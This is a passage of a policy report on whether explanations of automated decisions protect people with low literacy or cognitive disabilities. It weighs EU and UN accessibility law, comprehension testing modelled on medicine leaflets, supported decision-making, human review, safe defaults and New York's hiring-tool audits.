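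The July amendments also weakened the Act's duty on AI literacy. Organisations previously had to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff knew enough about AI. Now they have to support staff in developing that knowledge, but don't have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. Neither version required organisations to teach the people their systems make decisions about. The change still matters to those people, because a claimant who phones the office depends on what the person answering knows.

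### A disabled person with a right to accessible information

The European Accessibility Act comes closest to setting a reading level. Since 28 June 2025, banks serving consumers in the EU have had to keep certain information at or below level B2 on the European scale of language ability. Tjon Akon (2025), in *The Understandability of Accessible Consumer Banking Services Disclosures*, calls this the "understandability rule". The Act's broad definition of disability includes mental and intellectual impairments, and according to its recitals, older people and people with low literacy may benefit too.

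B2 is a high limit, because a person at that level can understand the main ideas of complex text on both concrete and abstract topics. Kooijmans places B2 one level above plain language and at least two above easy read, so a bank can comply with text that is considerably harder than either.

There is no reliable count of how many adults read below B2, because the European scale, which describes how people use a language, often one they are learning, has no official conversion to the levels in the OECD's Survey of Adult Skills. The 26% of adults who scored at or below Level 1 in that survey almost certainly read below B2. If B2 is about as demanding as Level 3, which is a guess, 57% would read below it. On either figure, text written at the B2 ceiling would be too hard for a large share of the people who most need protection.

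An assessor can also grade a text at B2 without meeting any readers. Tjon Akon points out that the scale doesn't specify how much a reader knows about finance, so it's unclear how much jargon is acceptable. Banning jargon could make a text longer and more ambiguous. Some people with conditions such as ADHD, autism or dyscalculia (difficulty with numbers) may not fully understand financial information without help, whatever its reading level.

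It is also unclear which documents the ceiling covers. Tjon Akon argues that it applies only to information about how the banking service works, not to contracts or to information required by separate credit laws. Some supervisors may take a broader view. If Tjon Akon is right, a letter refusing someone a loan would probably not be covered, because it concerns one applicant rather than the service. A bank could then have to describe its loan service at a level no higher than B2 but be allowed to write the refusal at university level, subject to the GDPR's vaguer requirement for plain language.

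Banks don't have to meet a requirement that would be a disproportionate burden or fundamentally alter the service. If a service falls short, the bank must correct it and tell the authorities. The Act also requires countries to let consumers take complaints to a court or public body. Countries must also let associations act for consumers, which is important for people who would find it difficult to bring a case themselves.

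The woman with the benefit letter gains little from any of this. The banking rule doesn't apply to her benefits office, and the EU's main accessibility law for public bodies covers websites and mobile apps, not letters in the post. The AI Act doesn't help her either. The European Commission confirms that Article 50 adds no accessibility requirements to existing ones. The European Disability Forum's *AI Act Implementation Toolkit* (2025) faults the Act for being built around risks instead of rights and for doing too little about accessibility in general-purpose and minimal-risk AI.

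#### What the UN Convention adds

Article 9 of the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities requires states that have ratified the convention to take measures to give disabled people access to information on an equal basis with others. Under Article 21, these states must provide information meant for the general public in accessible formats, promptly and at no extra cost, but they need only urge private companies to do the same. A letter about one person's payments is not information for the general public, so Article 9 is a better basis than Article 21 for demanding that it be accessible.

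Article 12 may be the most useful for people who would struggle with any letter. It requires states to give disabled people access to the support they may need to exercise their legal capacity, that is, to make decisions the law recognises as theirs. For someone with an intellectual disability, this could mean a supporter who goes through a decision with them and helps them appeal, but leaves the choice to them. In the study by Meng and colleagues, many carers instead made the choice themselves.

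The Convention also requires states to ensure reasonable accommodation, meaning changes that a particular disabled person needs and that don't impose a disproportionate burden. The UN committee that monitors the Convention distinguishes this from accessibility, which an organisation owes to groups of people before anyone asks for it. An office might meet its accessibility duty by offering every letter in easy read and as a recording. If a claimant with dementia still can't follow a letter, reasonable accommodation might require an official to phone her, explain it while her son listens, and phone again a week later.

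Accommodation fits the actual recipient better than any fixed reading level can. But the recipient usually has to reveal a disability and know what would help, and someone who has misread a letter may not realise it. People who read poorly because they left school early may have no claim, since low literacy alone is not usually a disability in law.

Disabled people can't normally use the Convention to sue a bank, because its duties fall on states. National courts vary in how far they apply those duties. In countries that have accepted an additional protocol, a person who has exhausted national remedies can complain to the UN committee, but the committee can't force a government to comply.

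The United States has signed the Convention but not ratified it, though its own disability law comes unusually close to a standard based on results. Under rules implementing the Americans with Disabilities Act, state and local bodies must take appropriate steps to communicate as effectively with disabled people as with others. If most claimants could understand a letter but those with intellectual disabilities could not, that would suggest the office had fallen short. But the office has no routine duty to check whether people understand, and the rules' examples of help, such as interpreters, captions and Braille, are mostly for people with hearing, sight or speech impairments. The judge in Idaho relied on the constitutional right to a fair process when he called for a helper for every participant.

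In 2025, Accessibility Standards Canada, a federal body, published a standard on disabled people and AI called *Accessible and Equitable Artificial Intelligence Systems*. It treats disabled people as possible builders and users of AI, as well as people AI systems make decisions about, and expects organisations to involve them throughout. Involving them could reveal problems that a reading-level formula would miss. But the standard is voluntary unless the government adopts it in regulations, so a person who receives an incomprehensible explanation can't rely on it to get a better one.

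## What would hold AI operators to account if explanations fail?

Lawmakers could require operators, the organisations that use AI to make decisions about people, to prove that readers understand their explanations. Europe already has a similar requirement for medicine leaflets. Lawmakers could instead require protections that work whether or not the affected person understands the explanation. Such protections could help more of the people who would struggle with any written explanation, but most of the evidence for them comes from a few legal cases and one city's hiring law, and some of it is discouraging.

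### How Europe tests medicine leaflets

A company that wants to sell a new medicine in the EU has to consult patients from the target group about the leaflet in the box and send the results to the regulator. The regulator looks for evidence that people who rely on the leaflet can understand it and act appropriately. No law on explaining AI decisions requires a bank or a benefits office to do as much to check that people understand its explanations.

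EU law doesn't prescribe a method, but the European Commission's *Guideline on the Readability of the Labelling and Package Leaflet* (2009) illustrates one. An interviewer meets one participant at a time, for up to 45 minutes, with a full-colour copy of the leaflet. The interviewer asks 12 to 15 questions aloud, worded differently from the leaflet so that participants can't answer by matching phrases. Participants find the information, put it in their own words and describe what they would do. The company revises the leaflet and repeats the test until 10 people do well enough, then confirms the result with 10 more.

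The leaflet passes if 90% of participants can find the information and 90% of those can show they understand it. That is 81% of all participants, which the European Commission translates as 16 out of 20. The leaflet has to reach that score on every question, so a good result on what the medicine is for can't make up for a bad one on side effects.

The method also works for documents that explain a decision. For *European Public Assessment Report (EPAR) summaries for the public* (2013), researchers tested a summary of how the EU's medicines agency decided to approve a medicine, using 40 members of the public in four rounds of 10. But the decision was about a medicine, so readers could not compare the reasons with facts about their own lives.

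Testing has not made every leaflet clear. According to FDAnews' *European Commission Calls on EMA to Clarify Package Leaflets, Product Summaries*, the Commission found that leaflets are often too complex, especially for older people and patients with lower literacy. Testing may still help, since untested leaflets might be worse. One likely weakness is that companies normally have to test only one language version and just review the translations.

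### What 16 out of 20 can hide

Twenty people are too few to measure understanding precisely. If 16 of them answer a question correctly, the true share among all similar readers could plausibly be from 58% to 92%. The table gives 95% confidence intervals for this and other results, calculated by the Wilson method, which suits small samples.

| People tested | Correct answers | Plausible share of all readers |
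|---|---|---|
| 20 | 16 | 58% to 92% |
| 20 | 20 | 84% to 100% |
| 100 | 80 | 71% to 87% |
| 400 | 320 | 76% to 84% |

If only 70% of readers would understand a point, the leaflet has a 24% chance of passing the question about it. A company that keeps revising and retesting gets several chances to pass by luck.

The whole test is stricter than these figures suggest because a leaflet must pass on every question. If exactly 80% of readers would get each of 12 questions right, and the results were independent, the leaflet would pass on all 12 less than 1% of the time. This is more reassuring for a medicine leaflet with many important points than for the letter to the woman whose benefits office counted wages from a job she had left, because she mainly needs to understand one thing.

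A bigger problem is that the leaflet can pass even if the same four people fail every question. The European Commission notes that the 16 people who succeed don't have to be the same on each question, but they could be, for example if 16 participants read well and four read badly.

Going by the OECD's figures, this could easily happen. Suppose the 26% of adults who score at or below Level 1 in literacy all misunderstand a sentence, and everyone else understands it. A random sample of 20 adults would still pass the sentence about 38% of the time. The chance is higher if the company recruits mostly confident readers.

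Companies don't have to include weak readers in their tests. The European Commission asks them to "try and include" people who find written information difficult and people who don't use written documents at work, but this is advice, and the method it applies to is optional. The Commission's list doesn't mention cognitive disability. The Commission also asks for participants who can imagine needing the medicine, which might lead a recruiter to turn away some people with intellectual disabilities. If carers will usually give the medicine, the company may test carers instead.

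A fairer rule would require the operator to test the letter separately with people who have low literacy, people with intellectual disabilities and any other group likely to receive it, and would forbid pooling the scores. Each test group could still be small, because a letter that only half of a group understood would have less than a 1% chance of reaching 16 out of 20. A test of this size can't show whether 75% or 85% of people understand a letter, but it is good at detecting one that a whole group struggles to understand.

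### Testing a decision letter

A benefits office could test its letter template on 20 people, though it can't test every letter that way before posting it. Participants would read about an imaginary claimant, look at her payslips and letter, and say whether the office had made a mistake. Only some of the letters should contain mistakes, and people who would normally have help should take the test both with and without it.

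Participants may find it harder to check an imaginary claimant's wages than their own, or they may do better because their rent doesn't depend on the answer. So the office would also need to phone some real recipients and ask what income it has on file for them.

Letters that a language model writes individually are harder to test because each reader gets a different version. The European Commission wants companies to test the leaflet exactly as they will supply it, down to the type size and paper. An office that sends individually written letters could test any fixed wording once and regularly test samples of the rest.

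A failed test also needs a consequence. A medicines regulator can refuse to approve a medicine, but a benefits office usually needs nobody's approval to send a letter. A law could forbid the office to cut payments with a letter based on a failed template. The law should also state that passing the test does not show whether a particular decision was right. Otherwise, the office could use its test results as a defence against a claimant who misunderstood the letter.

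Testing explanations with users is a sensible minimum, but in the earlier example of 1,000 wrongly cut payments, even perfect understanding raised corrections only from 16 to 32. So operators also need duties that don't depend on an explanation.

### Supporters and the person's own choice

In supported decision-making, the disabled person makes the decision and chooses who helps. The supporter might read the letter aloud, find the payslips, explain what an appeal involves, and pass the person's answer on to the office. Under guardianship, somebody else has the legal power to decide.

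The UN committee that monitors the disability convention wants countries to adopt supported decision-making in place of systems in which others decide for disabled people. If nobody can find out what someone wants, even after serious effort, the committee says supporters should follow the best interpretation of the person's will and preferences rather than do what they think is best for the person.

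The difference matters most when the woman and her sister disagree. Suppose the sister helps her understand that the office has counted the wrong wages, but the woman doesn't want to appeal because she is afraid of an investigation. Her sister can explain what usually happens in an appeal, find an adviser and ask her again the next day. If the sister files the appeal anyway, she has taken over the decision, even if she is right about the money.

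Supporters can easily slide into this, as many carers did in the study by Meng and colleagues. Others, such as a son who lives on his mother's benefits, may have interests of their own. Even a well-meaning helper can change a person's answers, as the care workers in the Dutch survey may have done.

Some safeguards are fairly cheap. The office could ask the person what they want before the supporter speaks, write down the answer in the person's own words, and let them replace the supporter at any time. It could also pay for independent supporters, since many people have nobody to ask and an official may be reluctant to fault a colleague's decision. These precautions are reasonable but need testing. In a trial, an office could assign supporters at random, then count how many errors it corrected and how often the final choice matched what the person had asked for.

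The office should also correct factual errors without requiring an appeal. Once the woman or her sister mentions that she left the job, the office should check its own records. Whether to appeal is a legal decision she needs support to make, and she shouldn't have to make it to get her wages recorded correctly.

### Human review before the decision takes effect

A human can check a decision before it harms anyone. *Invisible Agents, Uninformed Patients* (Brown and Yamoah, 2026) argues that human override should be a structural requirement for AI systems that diagnose patients in sub-Saharan Africa. In one of its cases, tuberculosis screening in Tanzania, software reads chest X-rays where there are too few radiologists. Staff may act on the result even though no clinician has looked at the X-ray. Patients don't learn that software has read it and have no formal way to ask a clinician to check.

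A right to request a review wouldn't help a patient who doesn't know there is anything to review. It would also miss false all-clears, which may be the most dangerous errors. A woman with tuberculosis who hears that her lungs are fine has no reason to request a review, so she goes home untreated and may infect her family.

Requiring a radiologist to check every X-ray, however, would remove much of the reason for using the software. Clinicians could instead check all the uncertain results and a random sample of the clear ones. Brown and Yamoah make a conceptual argument and did not test any form of review, so their paper is not evidence of how many errors clinicians would catch.

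Reviewers can also rely too much on the system they are meant to check. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, people who saw no explanation overrode wrong AI advice only 40% of the time. Suppose a benefits office plans 10,000 cuts, 1,000 of them wrong, and its reviewers catch errors at the same rate. They would stop 400 wrong cuts before anyone lost money, compared with the 16 corrections that letters led to in the earlier example. At 15 minutes a case, the reviews would take 2,500 hours.

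These numbers don't predict how well trained officials would do, because officials might do much better with payslips in front of them or much worse with a queue of cases. The office could have reviewers look at the records before they see the system's answer. It could also test whether they are really checking by including some answers it knows to be wrong and counting how many they catch.

### Safe defaults

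If the office can't review every case in time, it can still choose what happens in the meantime. A safe default keeps the woman's payment at the old rate until someone has reached her and confirmed her wages, while an unsafe one treats her silence as agreement. Idaho's freeze on budget cuts is an example of a safe default.

Such a default costs money when the cut turns out to be correct. If the office later demands the extra money back, the woman may be worse off than if it had cut her payment immediately. The rule would have to stop the office from recovering overpayments caused by its delay, at least from people who gave it honest information.

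Safe defaults are also harder to design for some decisions. A bank can't lend to every applicant while it checks its records, and delaying a refusal doesn't give the applicant any money. The nearest equivalent might be for the bank to confirm the applicant's income before the model uses it. In tuberculosis screening, it might be a second test for anyone with symptoms, whatever the software's result.

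### New York's hiring audits

An independent audit examines how a system treats many people, so it can find problems that no single applicant would notice. Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain automated tools to screen candidates to get an independent bias audit every year, post a summary online, and notify candidates about the tool.

The audits compare how often the tool selects people of different sexes and races. If it selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the impact ratio for women is 40% divided by 50%, or 0.8. Under a rule of thumb from federal discrimination guidelines, a ratio below 0.8 suggests a problem. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a very low one and keep using the tool, though other discrimination laws still apply.

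Few employers have published audits or notices. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 students check 391 employers, and they found audits from 18 and notices from 13. The rest did not necessarily break the law, since some may not use such tools and some may send notices by email. Employers also largely decide for themselves whether the law covers them, because it applies only if the tool replaces human judgment or counts for more than any other factor. Two employers using identical software could therefore reach opposite conclusions.

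Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance", because outsiders can count the employers that comply but can't identify those that don't. Employers have a reason not to publish an audit with bad results, since it could help a rejected applicant sue for discrimination. This may be partly why nearly all of the ratios in the published audits were above 0.8.

A longer search also found very few audits. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, spent hundreds of hours looking and by November 2024 had found 44 reports containing 116 audits. The audits covered about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. The city kept no central collection, and some employers replaced old audits with new ones at the same web address.

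Missing data also made the results less reliable. If a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 42 of 100 women, the ratio of women's selection rate to men's is 0.84. But if another 20 applicants didn't give their sex, and all were women whom the tool rejected, the true ratio would be 0.70. When Gerchick and colleagues allowed for such gaps, they found that many tools' ratios could fall below 0.8.

The city's rules also largely let auditors, or whoever sets their standards, decide how to get access to a tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it, as Cen and Alur point out in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024). A weak audit can therefore meet the same legal requirement as a thorough one.

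The city's enforcement was weak as well. The New York State Comptroller examined that enforcement for July 2023 to June 2025, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). When the Comptroller's staff phoned the city's hotline about hiring tools, 75% of their calls never reached the right department. The department had found one problem when it reviewed 32 companies' audits, but the Comptroller found at least 17 possible problems in the same 32.

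A complaint-based system that loses three out of four calls is bad for everyone, but especially for people who find phone calls or forms hard and may not try again. Before complaining, they would also have to discover that an employer had used a tool. Consumer Reports' *New Research* concluded that job seekers can't realistically find or use the required notices and audits.

The law offers even less to disabled applicants, because the audits it requires don't cover disability or age. A tool could reject almost every applicant with an intellectual disability and still produce perfect ratios. Adding disability to the tables wouldn't be easy, because many people don't disclose a disability and each condition may affect only a few applicants. Auditors could instead recruit disabled people to try the tool and see where it screens them out.

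Enforcement may now improve, as the department has agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, and WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) describes a bigger budget, more staff and a new data-analysis division. But the city's oversight of its own AI use has a similar weakness. State auditors criticised the city for relying on its agencies to report which AI tools they use, according to City & State (2026).

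New York's experience is therefore mostly evidence against letting operators decide whether they need an audit and where to publish it. A stronger law would define which systems it covers without relying on the operator's description, put every audit in a public register, and require the operator to fix or stop using a tool that fails. An auditor at a benefits office could compare 500 random decisions with the claimants' payslips. If 50 were wrong, the office's error rate would probably be around 10%, and the office could look for a common cause. The audit would still miss the woman's case unless the sample included it.

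### One complaint for many people

Once an audit or a few letters reveal a mistake that affects many people, a group complaint can get it fixed for all of them. A charity might collect 40 letters in which the benefits office counted wages from old jobs, then ask a court or regulator to order a recheck of every similar case, including those of people who never opened their letters.

In Idaho, one lawsuit came to protect everyone in the programme. Under the Robodebt scheme, individuals repeatedly won tribunal cases, but the government continued the scheme. The comparison is only suggestive, since the two countries' legal systems differ. But it shows why the form of a remedy matters, because an order to pay one claimant doesn't oblige the office to review anyone else's case.

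A public agency can also act for a group. New York City's data analysts helped recover $131.5 million from DoorDash for delivery workers, according to Law360's *NYC Data Chief On $131M DoorDash Wage Deal, New Division*. The dispute was about wages, not an AI system's decisions, but an agency could similarly search an operator's records for wrongly cut payments.

EU data protection law lets people authorise a non-profit organisation to complain for them, and lets each country decide whether such organisations may act without authorisation. Acting without authorisation is more useful for people who would never sign a form, but the organisation may pursue its own priorities, so it should consult the people it speaks for. Group complaints can also take years, need expert lawyers, and work poorly for mistakes that affect only one person, as a typing error in the woman's file probably would.

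### Banning a use

Lawmakers can also ban a practice, which protects people without requiring them to understand an explanation of it. Law360's *NYC Becomes 2nd City To Ban Data-Driven Pricing* reports that New York's City Council voted in November 2026 to stop companies from using personal data to charge customers different prices for the same product.

Somebody still has to catch the companies that ignore a ban, and customers who see only their own price can't easily do that. Bans also remove any benefits of the practice, such as lower prices for people with little money. A country can't ban benefits offices from working out payments, but it could ban particular steps, such as cutting a payment when no official has checked the wages the cut is based on.

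A bill introduced in New York that month takes a middle course. It would let the city act faster against companies that unfairly exploit a consumer's "lack of knowledge, ability, experience or capacity", WilmerHale reports. A clear notice alone wouldn't protect a company that still took unfair advantage of people who couldn't understand it. But courts would have a lot of room to decide what counts as unfair, and the bill covers consumers, not benefit claimants.

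### Is there a right to an explanation?

If these protections can work without explanations, operators may not need to give explanations at all. Legal scholars and philosophers disagree about this. Edwards and Veale (2017), in *Slave to the Algorithm*, fear that the search for a right to explanation in EU data protection law is a distraction, or encourages a "transparency fallacy". In *Enslaving the Algorithm* (2018), they describe this fallacy as "an illusion of remedy". An explanation appears to give people a way to fix a bad decision, but does not itself fix it.

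Edwards and Veale see more promise in other parts of the law. Some leave the work to the organisation, such as assessing a system's risks before using it, building in privacy from the start and obtaining certification. Others give people the right to have their personal data erased or to move it to another company. Experience with low-literacy readers strengthens the case for the duties on organisations but not for the individual rights, because people have to know they can ask for erasure and then ask for it, just as they do with an explanation.

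Vredenburgh (2021), in *The Right to Explanation*, defends a right to explanations. On this view, people have a right when limits on decision makers are needed to protect an important and widespread interest from a standing threat, without being too burdensome. Explanations protect people's interest in informed self-advocacy, which means being able to put their case to decision makers and adjust their own behaviour to the rules. This interest matters most in hierarchical institutions that people can't simply leave, such as the benefits office handling the woman's claim.

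Vredenburgh argues that people in this position can't plan or object unless they know which rules led to a decision and what is supposed to justify those rules. Suppose the woman's employer offers her an extra shift. She needs to know whether taking it will lower her payment, and even a perfectly accurate system that is audited every year won't help her decide if its rules are secret.

Other philosophers dispute how far such a right should go. Karlan and Kugelberg argue that a general right to explanation is often unnecessary, unfeasible or badly targeted, according to MINT Research's *Paper in Philosophy and Phenomenological Research (2025)*. *Explanation and agency* (2022) defends the broader principle that people have a moral right to an explanation of any choice that significantly affects them and that they don't understand, whether a machine or a person made it. Under it, people with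 low literacy or cognitive disabilities would have this right at least as often as anyone else. But the principle alone doesn't settle what an office owes someone who still doesn't understand after several explanations.

The two sides disagree less than it seems. Vredenburgh's argument is about what institutions owe people, while Edwards and Veale are mainly concerned with what will help them. An office can owe the woman an explanation and still be wrong to treat that explanation as her protection. The two sides would disagree if explanations took money or political attention away from audits and human review. Whether this happens is an empirical question, and the answer probably varies from place to place.

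Vredenburgh's argument also covers people who need help to use an explanation. If the woman can weigh the extra shift after her sister talks it through with her, she has the same interest in knowing the rules as anyone else. The argument is weaker for someone whose dementia is so severe that he can't make plans about his payments even with support. He still has a strong interest in receiving the right amount, so the checks that don't involve him matter more.

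### Explanations for someone else

An explanation can also help people who never see it, if it reaches someone who supports them. The supporter needs to know which facts the office recorded and how it used them. The woman's sister can then ask her about the bakery job and work out the effect of an extra shift. The office should get the woman's permission before sharing this with her sister, since she may not want her family to know her income.

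A court or regulator needs the rules, the changes to them and the data behind them, as the Idaho lawyers did. An auditor needs records of many decisions. The philosopher Seth Lazar argues that the public must be able to know how those in power govern, and to challenge it, according to MINT Research's *Legitimacy, Authority, Democracy, Explanation, in Oxford Studies in Political Philosophy*. On that view, an operator owes the public an account of its system even if no affected person asks for one.

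But an explanation given only to a court or an auditor doesn't help the woman plan. It may also reach them too late, after she has borrowed money for the rent. If she has a supporter, that person can explain the decision to her the same week. If a claimant has no supporter and can't use the letter, the office would have to check the wages itself before it cuts the payment.
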